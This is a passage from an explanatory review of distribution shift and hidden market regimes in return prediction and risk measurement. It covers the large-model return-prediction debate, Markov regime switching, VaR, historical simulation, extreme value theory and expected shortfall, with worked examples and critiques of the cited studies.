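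These are average monthly returns with mild shrinkage, a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. For 1930–1944, the third column averages over bandwidths because there is no earlier period to learn from. Position sizes are unlimited, which makes some of the figures absurd, so the differences between periods mean more than the levels. The large model avoided the linear model's disastrous returns in 1975–1989, but so did the linear model with strong shrinkage, and its full-sample average of 6.4% beat the large model's 5.75%.

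The best full-sample Sharpe ratio in the replication was 0.3, compared with 0.44 for holding the US market. A strategy with a lower ratio than the market can still be worth adding to a market portfolio, which is what the original significance test measures. But an average return of 3% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 implies a volatility of more than 100% a year, which few investors would tolerate.

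### Is drift the reason?

Uneven results don't prove that the link between inputs and returns changed, since luck alone would produce some variation. Coqueret and Laguerre also re-estimated a linear model every month on the latest 15 years of data and used an algorithm to look for sudden changes in the coefficients. The algorithm placed the clearest break in December 1982, with others in November 1963 and January 2002. These dates are uncertain because neighbouring estimates share 179 of their 180 months. The estimates would therefore drift slowly even if the true coefficients were constant, and slow drift is easy to mistake for a series of regimes. The number of breaks also depended on the minimum segment length the researchers chose.

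Second, they built artificial returns from the estimated coefficients, so that the model's link between inputs and returns held by construction. The strategy earned far more on these than on the real returns. But the artificial returns also contain no random noise, so the comparison probably overstates the harm that drift does.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the strategy's behaviour differently. When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data, with more weight on months whose inputs resemble today's. In the original experiment, the similarity of two months is roughly exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their inputs, so it falls from 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.14 at a distance of 1. Inputs such as the dividend–price ratio change slowly, so within a 12-month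 window the most similar month is nearly always the latest one. The forecast is therefore high when recent returns were high, which makes the strategy a bet on momentum. When the inputs change sharply, every past month is less similar to the current one, so all the weights fall and the bet gets smaller.

Nagel then built this strategy directly, without machine learning. Its weights decline steadily from the most recent month to the oldest of the past 12, and its scaling factor falls when the inputs are volatile. Its information ratio (the return that market exposure doesn't explain, divided by the volatility of that return) was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. After Nagel controlled for the simple strategy, the large model's unexplained return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

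The most telling test used artificial data in which high returns tend to be followed by low ones. A model that learned from its training data would have bet on reversals, but the large model still bet on momentum and lost money. This is a worse problem than concept shift, because the model was trained on the link it got wrong. Nagel also scrambled the 15 inputs to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their slow movement and changing volatility, and the strategy earned nearly as much as it had with the original inputs.

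The strategy tended to sell before recessions, which Malamud and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned to do so. Nagel argues that its positions shrink because the inputs become more volatile. Smaller positions may well help in a crisis, but only as long as momentum and volatility keep their old relationship to returns. Nagel found that almost all of the gains beyond those from market exposure came before the 1970s. Coqueret and Laguerre's strong results for 2005–2019 don't contradict this, because they also include profits from market exposure.

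### The other criticisms and the reply

Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted at least six papers that challenged the original study. Nagel summarises several of them, as do Coqueret and Laguerre. Berk objected that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, so no investor could have earned them. Buncic found that the benefit of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts from the different random sets before measuring performance, and that it reverses if the regression includes a constant. Cartea, Jin and Shi argued that errors in the inputs limit the gains from adding more features. Fallahgoul calculated that 12 months of data contain too little information to learn a complex relationship.

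Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or their findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. To Buncic, they argue that an average of many small models is in effect one large model, so its success counts in favour of complexity. That is a fair reply to Buncic's first point, but it doesn't explain why the model trades on momentum when its training data show reversals.

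Neither side has shown that large models are bad in general. The argument for large models is sound if the link is stable and the history is long. Nagel agrees that with decades of data the method would sensibly find past months that resembled the present and average what followed. But a longer history is also more likely to contain links that no longer hold.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on forecast error in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. The limit has separate parts for error from a model that is too simple, from too little data, and from training data gathered under conditions that differ from today's. A more complex model reduces the first part but increases the second. A longer history reduces the second but can increase the third, which covers both covariate shift and concept shift. Kelly and Malamud themselves have acknowledged,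 in a passage that Capponi and colleagues quote, that financial data are probably not stable over time.

Capponi and colleagues used returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 to test a method that chooses the model and the length of its training history together. Over the whole period, the method reached an R² of 0.049, meaning its squared error was 4.9% lower than that of always forecasting zero. This R² was 14% higher than that of the best method with a fixed history length.

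Old data were a serious handicap in one of the three recessions in the sample. In 1990, the methods with medium and long histories did worse than a forecast of zero, while the shortest history scored 0.009 and the adaptive method 0.027. In 2001, the best long history scored 0.117, close to the adaptive method's 0.125. In the 2008 crisis, when old data might have been expected to be least useful, the best long history did about as well as any other method, scoring 0.039 against the adaptive method's 0.041.

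## Hidden regimes and changing proportions of calm and crisis

In the 2008 recession, training on long histories worked about as well as any other method Capponi and colleagues tested, possibly because the market had returned to earlier conditions. P(y|x) can change simply because a crisis has become more likely, even if calm markets and crises each behave as they always have.

Let z stand for the regime, which the model does not observe. Then

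P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the regimes. P(z|x) is the probability of each regime on a day with inputs x, and P(y|x, z) describes the outcomes within that regime. A model that sees only x learns the average of the regimes, weighted as they were in training. If P(z|x) changes, the average changes too, and by definition that is a concept shift.

In the earlier toy market, x alone determined the standard deviation of the next return. Suppose instead that, on days with one particular value of x, the standard deviation is 1% if the market is calm and 4% if it is in crisis. The model's VaR is 2.326%, which is correct for calm days. Losses exceed it on 1% of calm days but on 28% of crisis days, because a 2.326% loss is then only 0.58 standard deviations below the mean. If 1% of the days with this x are crisis days, losses exceed the VaR on 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 28%, or about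 1.3%, of them. If 30% are crisis days, the rate is 9.1%, equivalent to 23 days in a trading year. The correct VaR rises from 2.4% to 7.3%, although the distribution of returns within each regime is unchanged.

If the analyst can add z to the inputs, the model can use a VaR of 2.326% in calm and 9.304% in crisis. Exceptions then occur on 1% of days however common crises become. A change in the proportion of crisis days now alters only the distribution of the inputs, so it is a covariate shift. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the market, as it did for the Swiss franc and the cost of intervention.

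Share prices can be more than four times as volatile in a crisis as in a calm market. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, a survey by Ang and Timmermann (2012), notes that markets often change their behaviour abruptly and then keep the new behaviour for some time, and that average returns, volatilities and correlations often differ between regimes. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) fitted three regimes to eight indicators of market stress. Annualised share-price volatility was 9.4% in the calmest regime, 18.1% in the middle one and 44.4% in the crisis regime.

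### How the mix changes the link

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a change in a hidden variable z can cause covariate shift, label shift and concept shift all at once if z affects both inputs and outcomes. A crisis fits this description because high recent volatility and large returns both become more common, and a given level of volatility implies a different probability of large returns. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes within each regime, P(x, y|z), stays fixed, but this is of limited use to an analyst who can't observe z.

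A formula by Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, shows how far the link moves. For two regimes, it amounts to

new odds of crisis at x = old odds of crisis at x × (new overall odds of crisis / old overall odds of crisis)

The odds of crisis are the probability of crisis divided by the probability of calm. In the example, raising the overall share of crisis days from 2% to about 46% raises the probability of crisis at x from 1% to 30%. This probability changes little where x already makes the regime nearly certain. If x identifies the regime exactly, the odds at x are zero or infinite, so multiplying them has no effect and the change in the share of crisis days is only a covariate shift.

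Importance weighting on x can't correct the error, because all the days in the example have the same x and so get the same weight, whichever regime they came from. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error that remains for a model that assumes covariate shift. In the example, it is the change in the probability of crisis times the difference between the regimes, (0.30 − 0.01) × (28% − 1%), or about 7.8 percentage points.

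An analyst can sometimes work out the new mix without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a warning signal based on the inputs comes on in 5% of calm days and 80% of crisis days. If it comes on in 35% of recent days, the crisis share c must satisfy

0.05 × (1 − c) + 0.80 × c = 0.35

so c is 40%. The training data must include crisis days, or there would be no way to know the 80%, and the signal must behave in this crisis as it did in earlier ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that a similar calculation is possible even if nobody recorded the regimes in training. It requires a noisy stand-in for the hidden variable, such as a patient's home region for income, and a further variable that carries the whole effect of x on y within each regime. Market data rarely come with anything so convenient.

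A proxy for the hidden variable is also useful as an ordinary input. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments in which y rose with x, but a hidden variable gave the environments with high x lower y overall. A linear regression on x alone found that y fell as x rose, which was wrong in every environment. Adding each environment's average x and other summary statistics corrected the sign, and adding an input related to the hidden variable improved the predictions further. This may explain an earlier result by Nastl and Hardt, who found on 16 datasets that models with all the available inputs did better on unfamiliar data than models restricted to the likely causes of the outcome. For a risk model, an index such as the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by option prices, may be worth including even if it doesn't cause losses. Lenders have a similar problem when their records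 omit relevant facts about borrowers.

### Inferring the regime from returns

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) introduced the best-known way to estimate a hidden regime and applied it to US economic growth. The method treats the hidden regime as a Markov chain, so the probability of tomorrow's regime depends only on today's. Speech-recognition researchers called such processes hidden Markov models.

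In the toy market, suppose that each calm day has a 0.1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and each crisis day has a 5% chance of being the last. Crises then last 20 days on average and take up about 2% of all days in the long run, because 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05) is 0.0196. The analyst can't see the regimes, only the returns, which have a standard deviation of 1% in calm and 4% in crisis.

*Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) describes how to calculate the probability of crisis each day in two steps. The first forecasts today's probability before today's return is known. Suppose a crisis continues the next day with probability 0.95 and follows a calm day with probability 0.001. If the probability of crisis yesterday was 1%, today's is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 1.05%. The second step uses Bayes' rule to update this forecast with today's return. A return of −3% is 17 times as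 likely in crisis as in calm, so the odds of crisis rise 17-fold and the probability becomes 15.3%. The next day's forecast starts from that figure.

| Day | Return | Crisis probability before the return | 99% VaR | Crisis probability after the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 15.3% |
| 2 | +3% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 74.4% |
| 3 | −2% | 70.7% | 8.8% | 79.7% |
| 4 | +0.5% | 75.7% | 8.9% | 46.7% |

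The loss on the first day exceeds the VaR, which rises only afterward. With these numbers, any return larger than about 1.7% in either direction raises the probability of crisis, and any smaller one lowers it.

In practice the analyst must also estimate the two standard deviations and the two switching probabilities. The first step gives a probability density for each day's return, the average of the calm and crisis densities weighted by the forecast probabilities. The product of these densities over all days is the likelihood of the whole history, and the analyst picks the parameters that maximize it.

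The model allows for crises from the start, so a crisis is not a distribution shift in the long run. A shift appears because training and test data cover only limited periods. In eight years of 250 trading days each, the toy market has about two crises on average, but a history of that length that starts in calm has a 14% chance of containing none.

### Hindsight and fragile estimates

Later returns also give information about earlier regimes. Given the returns through day 4 in the table, the probability that the crisis had already begun on day 1 is 61%, compared with the 15.3% that the analyst could calculate on day 1. Statisticians call the revised figure a smoothed probability. It suits historical analysis, but a trading strategy or risk model tested on smoothed probabilities would seem to respond much faster than it could have in real time.

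Fitting the model to the whole sample has the same effect, because later data affect how the model groups the earlier months. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) avoids this by refitting its models on past data only, every month from January 1990 to April 2026. Its trading signal stays in each regime for at least four months, which prevents false alarms but delays its reaction to a short crisis. Shu and Mulvey (2024), in *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals*, similarly use a method that penalises each change of regime, and describe the aim as recognising that a shift has happened, not predicting it.

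The evidence that regimes are real features of the data is reasonably good for recessions. Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, reports a simple two-regime model fitted to US economic growth from 1947 to 2004 without using the official recession dates. The model's estimates were close to the figures calculated from those dates.

| | From the official recession dates | From growth figures alone |
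|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in expansions | 4.5% | 4.62% |
| Annual growth in recessions | −1.2% | −0.48% |
| Probability that an expansion continues for another quarter | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Probability that a recession continues for another quarter | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Since 2005, Hamilton has published the model's recession probabilities every quarter without revising them. They have tracked the official recession dates well, though each appears about four months after the date it refers to. A bank could not wait that long in a market crisis, but it has daily data to work with.

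The original 1989 estimates were less secure. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, applied the same model to revised figures and found similar estimates only for the same years, 1952 to 1984, and only when the search for the best parameters began from particular values. Two other sets of parameters fitted better, but their low-growth regimes were sharp falls in output that lasted little more than a quarter, which is not what economists mean by a recession. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, Hamilton's solution disappeared. Boldin's result is compatible with the 2014 figures, which come from a simpler model and a longer period, but it shows how easily a computer can find regimes that don't match the ones the analyst has in mind.

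The number of regimes is also hard to test. If there is really only one, the switching probabilities have no true value to estimate, and the usual statistic for comparing the fit of one-regime and two-regime models no longer follows its standard distribution. Analysts therefore have some freedom in choosing the number, which they can abuse. If they give every crisis its own regime, any change in the market counts as a change in the mix, but the history of the other regimes doesn't help forecast that change. The hidden-regime account is useful only if regimes recur. Hamilton contrasts it with a model by Chib in which the market moves from one set of parameters to the next and never returns.

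### What a change in proportions costs

If regimes do come back, the cost of a change in their proportions is simple arithmetic. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, builds a theory on it. Take a model that has already been trained, and write L_calm and L_crisis for its average loss in each regime, where loss again means forecast error. If the share of crisis days is c_old in training and c_new in use, the average losses are

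training: (1 − c_old) × L_calm + c_old × L_crisis

use: (1 − c_new) × L_calm + c_new × L_crisis

Subtracting the first from the second gives

extra loss = (c_new − c_old) × (L_crisis − L_calm)

If a model's loss averages 1 in calm and 9 in crisis, its overall average loss rises from 1.16 to 4.2 when the crisis share rises from 2% to 40%. The increase of 3.04 is the change in crisis share, 0.38, times the difference in loss between the regimes, 8. It would be zero if the crisis share stayed the same or if the model did equally well in both regimes.

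The formula assumes that the model's loss within each regime stays the same. If the new crisis is also worse than earlier ones and raises the crisis loss from 9 to 15, the average loss in use is 6.6. The changed mix of calm and crisis accounts for 3.04 of the total increase of 5.44, and the worse crisis accounts for the other 2.4 (0.40 × 6).

Poudel argues that when the mix changes a lot, all models of a given type deteriorate together, and that the remedy is to adjust the training mix instead of changing the model. The remedy doesn't follow from the formula. In the earlier example, the model with a constant VaR had exceptions on 1% of calm days and 28% of crisis days, so its overall exception rate depends heavily on the mix. The model with z among its inputs had exceptions on 1% of days in both regimes, so a change in the mix would not affect its rate. Poudel acknowledges that the choice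 of model affects the second factor.

### Training on calm data alone

When the training data contain no crisis days, Poudel proves that some extra loss is unavoidable in the worst case. He considers two possible worlds in which a certain input never occurs in calm markets but occurs on some crisis days. The correct forecast for that input is "up" in the first world and "down" in the second. The worlds are otherwise identical, so no method can use calm data to tell them apart. Whatever a method forecasts for that input, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

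Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next day is a crisis day, and half of crisis days have the unfamiliar input. That input then occurs with probability 5%, and the guaranteed extra error is half of that, or 2.5%. A million more calm days would leave it at 2.5%. (Poudel's general formula gives twice this amount, but the proof takes the difference between the regimes to be half the size that the paper's own definition implies, so the argument supports only the lower figure.)

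The result is a quantitative version of the missing-support problem. It describes the worst case, so a model trained in calm markets won't necessarily fail in a crisis. The analyst who knew that the standard deviation of the next return was b times x could rule out one of the two worlds in advance, estimate b from calm days alone and use it in a crisis. Poudel's bound applies when nothing the analyst knows connects behaviour in a crisis to behaviour in calm.

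A few crisis days in the training data remove the fixed minimum. The worst-case extra error then shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but slowly, because neighbouring days tend to belong to the same regime and repeat much of the same information. Poudel's method divides the history into blocks long enough to be nearly independent of one another. Because the toy market rarely switches regime, its blocks have to be 227 days long, so eight years of daily data count as only eight blocks. Eight is a cautious figure, but the history also contains only about two crises.

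### A test on ten stock indices

Poudel tested the theory on daily prices from 2000 to 2025 for ten stock indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225. A two-regime hidden Markov model, fitted to each index's returns and its volatility over the past 20 days, labelled every day as calm or crisis. Poudel trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on eight years of data and used them to forecast whether the index would rise or fall on each day of the next two years. Moving the training and test periods forward two years at a time gave 84 test windows across the ten indices.

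For each window, Poudel calculated a predicted penalty by multiplying the difference between the crisis shares in training and in use by a measure of how different the two regimes are. The rank correlation between this penalty and the size of the actual gap in error was 0.729, with a 95% interval from 0.635 to 0.801. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was positive for all ten indices, from 0.372 for the Dow Jones to 0.949 for the EURO STOXX 50, which had only five windows.

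This calculation uses the crisis share of the two years being forecast, which nobody knows in advance. When Poudel replaced it with an estimate from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.084, with an interval from −0.097 to 0.272. Poudel concludes that regimes are obvious afterwards but cannot be seen in advance, and presents the method as a way to examine past failures, not as a forecasting tool.

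The correlation of 0.729 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted penalty and the "actual" gap share a factor. Poudel measured the errors on calm and crisis days in the two test years and averaged them twice, once with the old crisis share and once with the new one. The "actual" gap is the difference between these two averages, not between a model's error in training and its error in use. By the formula above, it has to equal the difference in shares times the difference in errors. The predicted penalty is the same difference in shares times a number that hardly varied, at 0.93 ± 0.02. If the difference in errors were pure noise, unrelated to the difference in shares but varying by similar proportions, the rank correlation would still be around 0.69.

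This procedure also can't detect a change within a regime, so it didn't test the most important assumption, that one crisis is like another. The formula would have held just as exactly if crises in the test years had been nothing like those in the training years, because the errors all come from the test years.

The 0.93 comes from a classifier that distinguished calm days from crisis days with about 96.5% accuracy. Its inputs were past returns and recent volatility, and its labels came from a model fitted to returns and recent volatility, so high accuracy was almost guaranteed. This accuracy does not show that an investor could have recognised a crisis from other data.

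Forecasting the direction of the next day's return is also a poor test of how much crises harm a model, because accuracy is close to 50% in any regime. The difference between the errors in calm and crisis was therefore probably small. A risk model's errors differ far more, as with the 1% and 28% in the earlier example, but Poudel didn't test VaR or any other measure of large losses. The 84 windows also aren't independent, because they cover only about nine separate two-year periods and stock markets around the world tend to fall together. The reported interval is therefore probably too narrow.

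The low correlation of 0.084 was calculated with an unsuitable estimate of the future crisis share. Poudel used the probability of moving from calm to crisis in a single day, although the test windows last two years. In the toy market, that probability is 0.1%, but the expected crisis share over the next 500 days, starting from calm, is 1.9%. A more suitable estimate might do somewhat better.

There is still reason to expect little from it. The 1.9% is almost equal to the long-run share of 2%, so the best forecast in the toy market would be that not much will change. Large gaps arise when the next two years happen to contain more crisis days than usual, which cannot be predicted if the switching probability is constant. An analyst can instead let the probability depend on observable conditions, but Hamilton notes that the data often contain too few regime changes to estimate such a relationship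 accurately.

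## How calm data understate extreme losses

Every day in the training data helps a model forecast whether an index will rise or fall, which was the task in Poudel's test. Few days help it forecast extreme losses, and most of those are crisis days. In the toy market with hidden regimes, about 98% of days are calm and 2% are crisis days, with normally distributed returns whose standard deviations are 1% and 4%. The probability of losing more than 5% in a day is

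0.98 × 0.0000003 + 0.02 × 0.1056 = 0.0021

so a loss that large comes about every 1.9 years. Only about one in 7,500 of these losses falls on a calm day.

An analyst who had seen only calm days and assumed a normal distribution would expect a 5% loss about once in 14,000 years. Including the crisis days only partly corrects this estimate. The overall variance becomes 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 16 = 1.30, which gives a standard deviation of 1.14%. Under a normal distribution with that variance, a 5% loss is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean and would occur about once in 690 years.

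| | Normal model, calm days only | Normal model, correct overall variance | True mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 1.64% | 1.88% | 1.70% |
| 99% VaR | 2.33% | 2.65% | 2.58% |
| 99.9% VaR | 3.09% | 3.52% | 6.58% |
| Average wait for a loss beyond 5% | 14,000 years | 690 years | 1.9 years |

The model with the correct variance is slightly too cautious at 95% and 99%, so its exception count would look fine, but at 99.9% its VaR is about half what it should be. For real portfolios, VaR seems to fall short at lower confidence levels. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, tested several VaR methods on simulated portfolios and found their estimates accurate at 95% but usually too low at 99%.

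The tail is also the part of the distribution most sensitive to a change in regime. If the share of crisis days doubles to 4%, losses beyond 1% become barely more common, rising from 16.4% of days to 16.8%, but losses beyond 5% become twice as common.

Analysts have little data on extreme losses. In 250 days, only two or three returns should fall beyond the 99% VaR. Even if all the returns come from one calm regime and are normally distributed, estimating the VaR directly from the largest losses gives a standard error of about 10%. Estimating the standard deviation from all 250 days and multiplying it by 2.326 cuts that to 4.5%. The second method is more precise because it also uses ordinary days, but it works only if extreme days follow the same normal distribution as ordinary ones.

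Kurtosis measures how far they depart from a normal curve. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for every normal distribution. For the mixture it is

3 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 256) / 1.30² = 10.8

Crisis days make up 2% of the sample but contribute 25% of the variance and 84% of the average fourth power. Without them, the sample has a kurtosis of about 3, so an analyst who checks calm data for heavy tails will find none. *Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) reports a kurtosis of 13.8 for daily changes in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2026.

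*The Origin of Fat Tails* (2013) applies the same idea to real data, with many levels of market stress instead of two regimes. The resulting model makes a crash like that of October 1987 74 orders of magnitude more likely than a single normal curve does, but still extraordinarily unlikely. This suggests that the stress levels in the sample didn't cover a day like that one.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

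In August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer model lost large sums within days. On 13 August, Goldman Sachs and a group of outside investors announced they were putting $3 billion into one of Goldman's funds, which then held $3.6 billion, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*. David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

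*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how improbable a loss of 25 standard deviations, or "sigmas", would be if losses followed a normal distribution. Commentators had suggested once in 100,000 years, but that is roughly the frequency of a 5.4-sigma loss.

| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Expected once every |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
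| 5 | 13,932 years |
| 6 | 4 million years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Dowd and colleagues compare the last figure to winning the national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Tails heavier than the normal curve's would make a 25-sigma loss much more likely. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with very heavy tails, such a loss comes about once in 300 years, so a bank could meet one. Dowd and colleagues are too quick to dismiss this defence on the grounds that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But heavy tails alone can't explain several such losses in a row. If days were independent, two consecutive ones would come about once in 20 million years under the same distribution. A run of them suggests that the standard deviation itself had changed.

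Viniar didn't explain how Goldman had measured the standard deviation. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%. From 7 to 9 August 2007 it lost 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations of a three-day return. The next day it gained 5.92%, or 11.4 daily standard deviations.

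Those counts depend heavily on which year's volatility is used. In the same simulation, the daily standard deviation was 1.68% in 2000, and it fell for most of the next five years. By the volatility of 2000, the three-day loss was only 2.4 standard deviations. *WARNING* (2010) argues that a longer history of returns would have done little to explain the losses, because markets change and even unlimited data can't remove that uncertainty. That is probably true of the cause, which Khandani and Lo believe was a forced sale by one or more large funds. But a longer history would have shown that the strategy could be three times as volatile as it had been in 2006.

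A 25-sigma claim is therefore evidence about the model. Khandani and Lo conclude that returns either have extremely heavy tails or have a standard deviation that changes over time and occasionally jumps. Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence is. Suppose one model has a constant standard deviation of 1% and the other is the mixture above. A loss of 10% or more has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the first and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ under the second. After one such loss, an analyst who initially considered the first model a trillion times more likely should consider the second about 16 million times more likely.

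*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies this reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event. The book's rule of thumb is to reject the normal distribution after any move of more than four or five standard deviations. It also rejects the usual fix of keeping the normal curve and letting its variance change from day to day.

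Li and Peng divided each day's change in the S&P 500 by the volatility that a GARCH model estimated for that day. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, fell from about 11 to about 2. Changing volatility therefore accounts for most of the heavy tail, but not all of it.

Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, was still using similar language in January 2015, when he described the jump in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*. That standard deviation came from years when a central bank had been holding the exchange rate steady.

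### Windows without a crisis

Historical simulation does not assume that returns follow a normal curve. The analyst calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 days, sorts the results, and takes the third-worst as the 99% VaR. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) explains that the method is attractive because real returns have heavy tails and it keeps whatever shape they have. But it gives every day in the window the same weight, as if all of them came from one unchanging distribution, and it can't produce a loss larger than the worst one in the window. In the toy market, a 250-day window that begins in calm has a 78% chance of containing no crisis.

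The method reacts slowly even after a crisis arrives. On 19 October 1987, US share prices suffered their worst one-day fall on record, and Pritsker found that the next day's VaR for a portfolio holding the S&P 500 was almost unchanged. The crash became the worst day in the window and moved the old second-worst day to third, but that day's loss was close to the old third-worst loss. It takes three new extreme losses before the VaR depends only on them. In the toy market, a crisis day has a 28% chance of producing a loss beyond the calm VaR, so three such losses take about 11 days on average, and crises last only 20 days.

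A variant by Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw gives recent days more weight. The latest day gets a weight of just over 1% or 3%, depending on the setting, so a new worst loss becomes the VaR immediately. This worked for an investor who held shares in October 1987. For an investor who had bet against them, the crash was a huge profit, so the VaR didn't change. That investor lost more than the VaR on each of the next two days as prices partly recovered.

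Pritsker proved that this flaw is general. In both versions, the VaR can rise only after a loss that exceeds it, which should happen on 1% of days if the VaR is right. But if volatility follows a GARCH model and is at its long-run average, risk rises after any move larger than one standard deviation in either direction, which happens on about 32% of days.

A longer window is more likely to include a crisis but takes longer to reflect a new one. Using forecasts from 2006 to 2025, *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) tested two methods that choose the window length each day. The methods beat most fixed windows overall, though one of them appeared to overreact to brief shocks.

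### Extrapolating from one regime

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses larger than any in the data. Its main result, due to Pickands, is that for a wide range of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(loss > u + z, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/s)^(−1/ξ)

The scale s measures how large the excess losses typically are, and the shape ξ measures how slowly their probability declines. The probability falls exponentially if ξ is zero, the tail is heavy if ξ is positive, and there is a largest possible loss if ξ is negative. The analyst fits s and ξ to the largest losses and ignores the middle of the distribution.

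This method doesn't rely on ordinary days, but it still depends on the regime that produced the losses. The standard version assumes that all the losses are independent and come from one distribution. In *A changepoint approach for the identification of financial extreme regimes*, Lattanzi and Leonelli (2019) instead let the tail of the distribution change at unknown dates, which they estimated from the data. They applied this to daily returns on shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland, which needed a government rescue in the financial crisis.

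| | April 2003 to July 2007 | July 2007 to June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape ξ | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Scale s | 0.67 | 2.36 |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days, from the fitted model | 3.8% | 30.9% |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days, actual | 3.6% | 25.5% |

The model for the calm period described that period well. If half of all days bring a loss, its central estimates imply a one-day loss of 10% about once in a thousand years. At the upper end of the 95% interval for ξ, 0.13, such a loss occurs about once in 30 years. An honest analyst in 2007 would have reported both estimates, but neither was close to what happened over the next three years. Extreme value theory gave the least unrealistic estimate for the franc, at once in a century. Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory in Risk Management*, had already judged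 optimism about the method partly appropriate and partly exaggerated.

Fitting one tail to data from several regimes doesn't solve the problem. When Lattanzi and Leonelli simulated data from three regimes with tail shape parameters of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, a single fit estimated the parameter at 0.30, which was wrong for all three.

A volatility estimate can correct for a change in the scale of extreme losses, but not in their shape. Li and Peng found no meaningful difference in shape for the S&P 500, where it averaged 0.304 in crisis periods and 0.312 in calm ones. They also showed that a jump in volatility can look like a change of shape in common rolling estimates. The scale did change a great deal. A 99% VaR that they fitted to 1990–1999 and never updated was too low on 10.7% of days in the 2008–09 crisis, and updating only the scale removed more than half of those failures. After they filtered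 out volatility, the shape still varied over the years, but the changes did not coincide with crises, and the result weakened when they used fewer extreme losses.

The contrast with the Royal Bank of Scotland may arise because the index covers 500 companies, while the Royal Bank of Scotland was a single bank close to failure. The crisis estimate for the bank is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for ξ from 0.16 to 0.61.

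### Expected shortfall

The average losses in the table for the Royal Bank of Scotland are expected shortfalls, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall depends on how large those losses are. For a normal distribution, the 99% expected shortfall is 2.665 standard deviations, 15% more than the VaR. For a heavy tail with shape ξ, it is roughly VaR/(1 − ξ), so at a shape of 0.30 it is about 43% more than the VaR.

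| | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Calm days only | 2.33% | 2.67% |
| Mixture, 2% crisis days | 2.58% | 3.99% |
| Crisis days only | 9.30% | 10.66% |

In the first two rows, adding the crisis days raises the VaR by 11% but the expected shortfall by half, because most of the new losses are far beyond the VaR. An analyst whose data include some crisis days will therefore get a much clearer warning from expected shortfall than from VaR.

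An analyst whose data include no crisis days will underestimate crisis risk with either value at risk (VaR) or expected shortfall. The true risk on a crisis day is four times the calm estimate on both measures, so switching measures without also changing the data, for example to a stressed period, leaves the error the same size. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate. With 250 days of data, a 99% figure is the average of two or three losses. The heavy-tail formula is an alternative, but its result depends strongly on the tail parameter ξ. Li and Peng's estimates of ξ for the S&P 500 ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the years, which puts expected shortfall anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 times VaR.

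### When everything falls together

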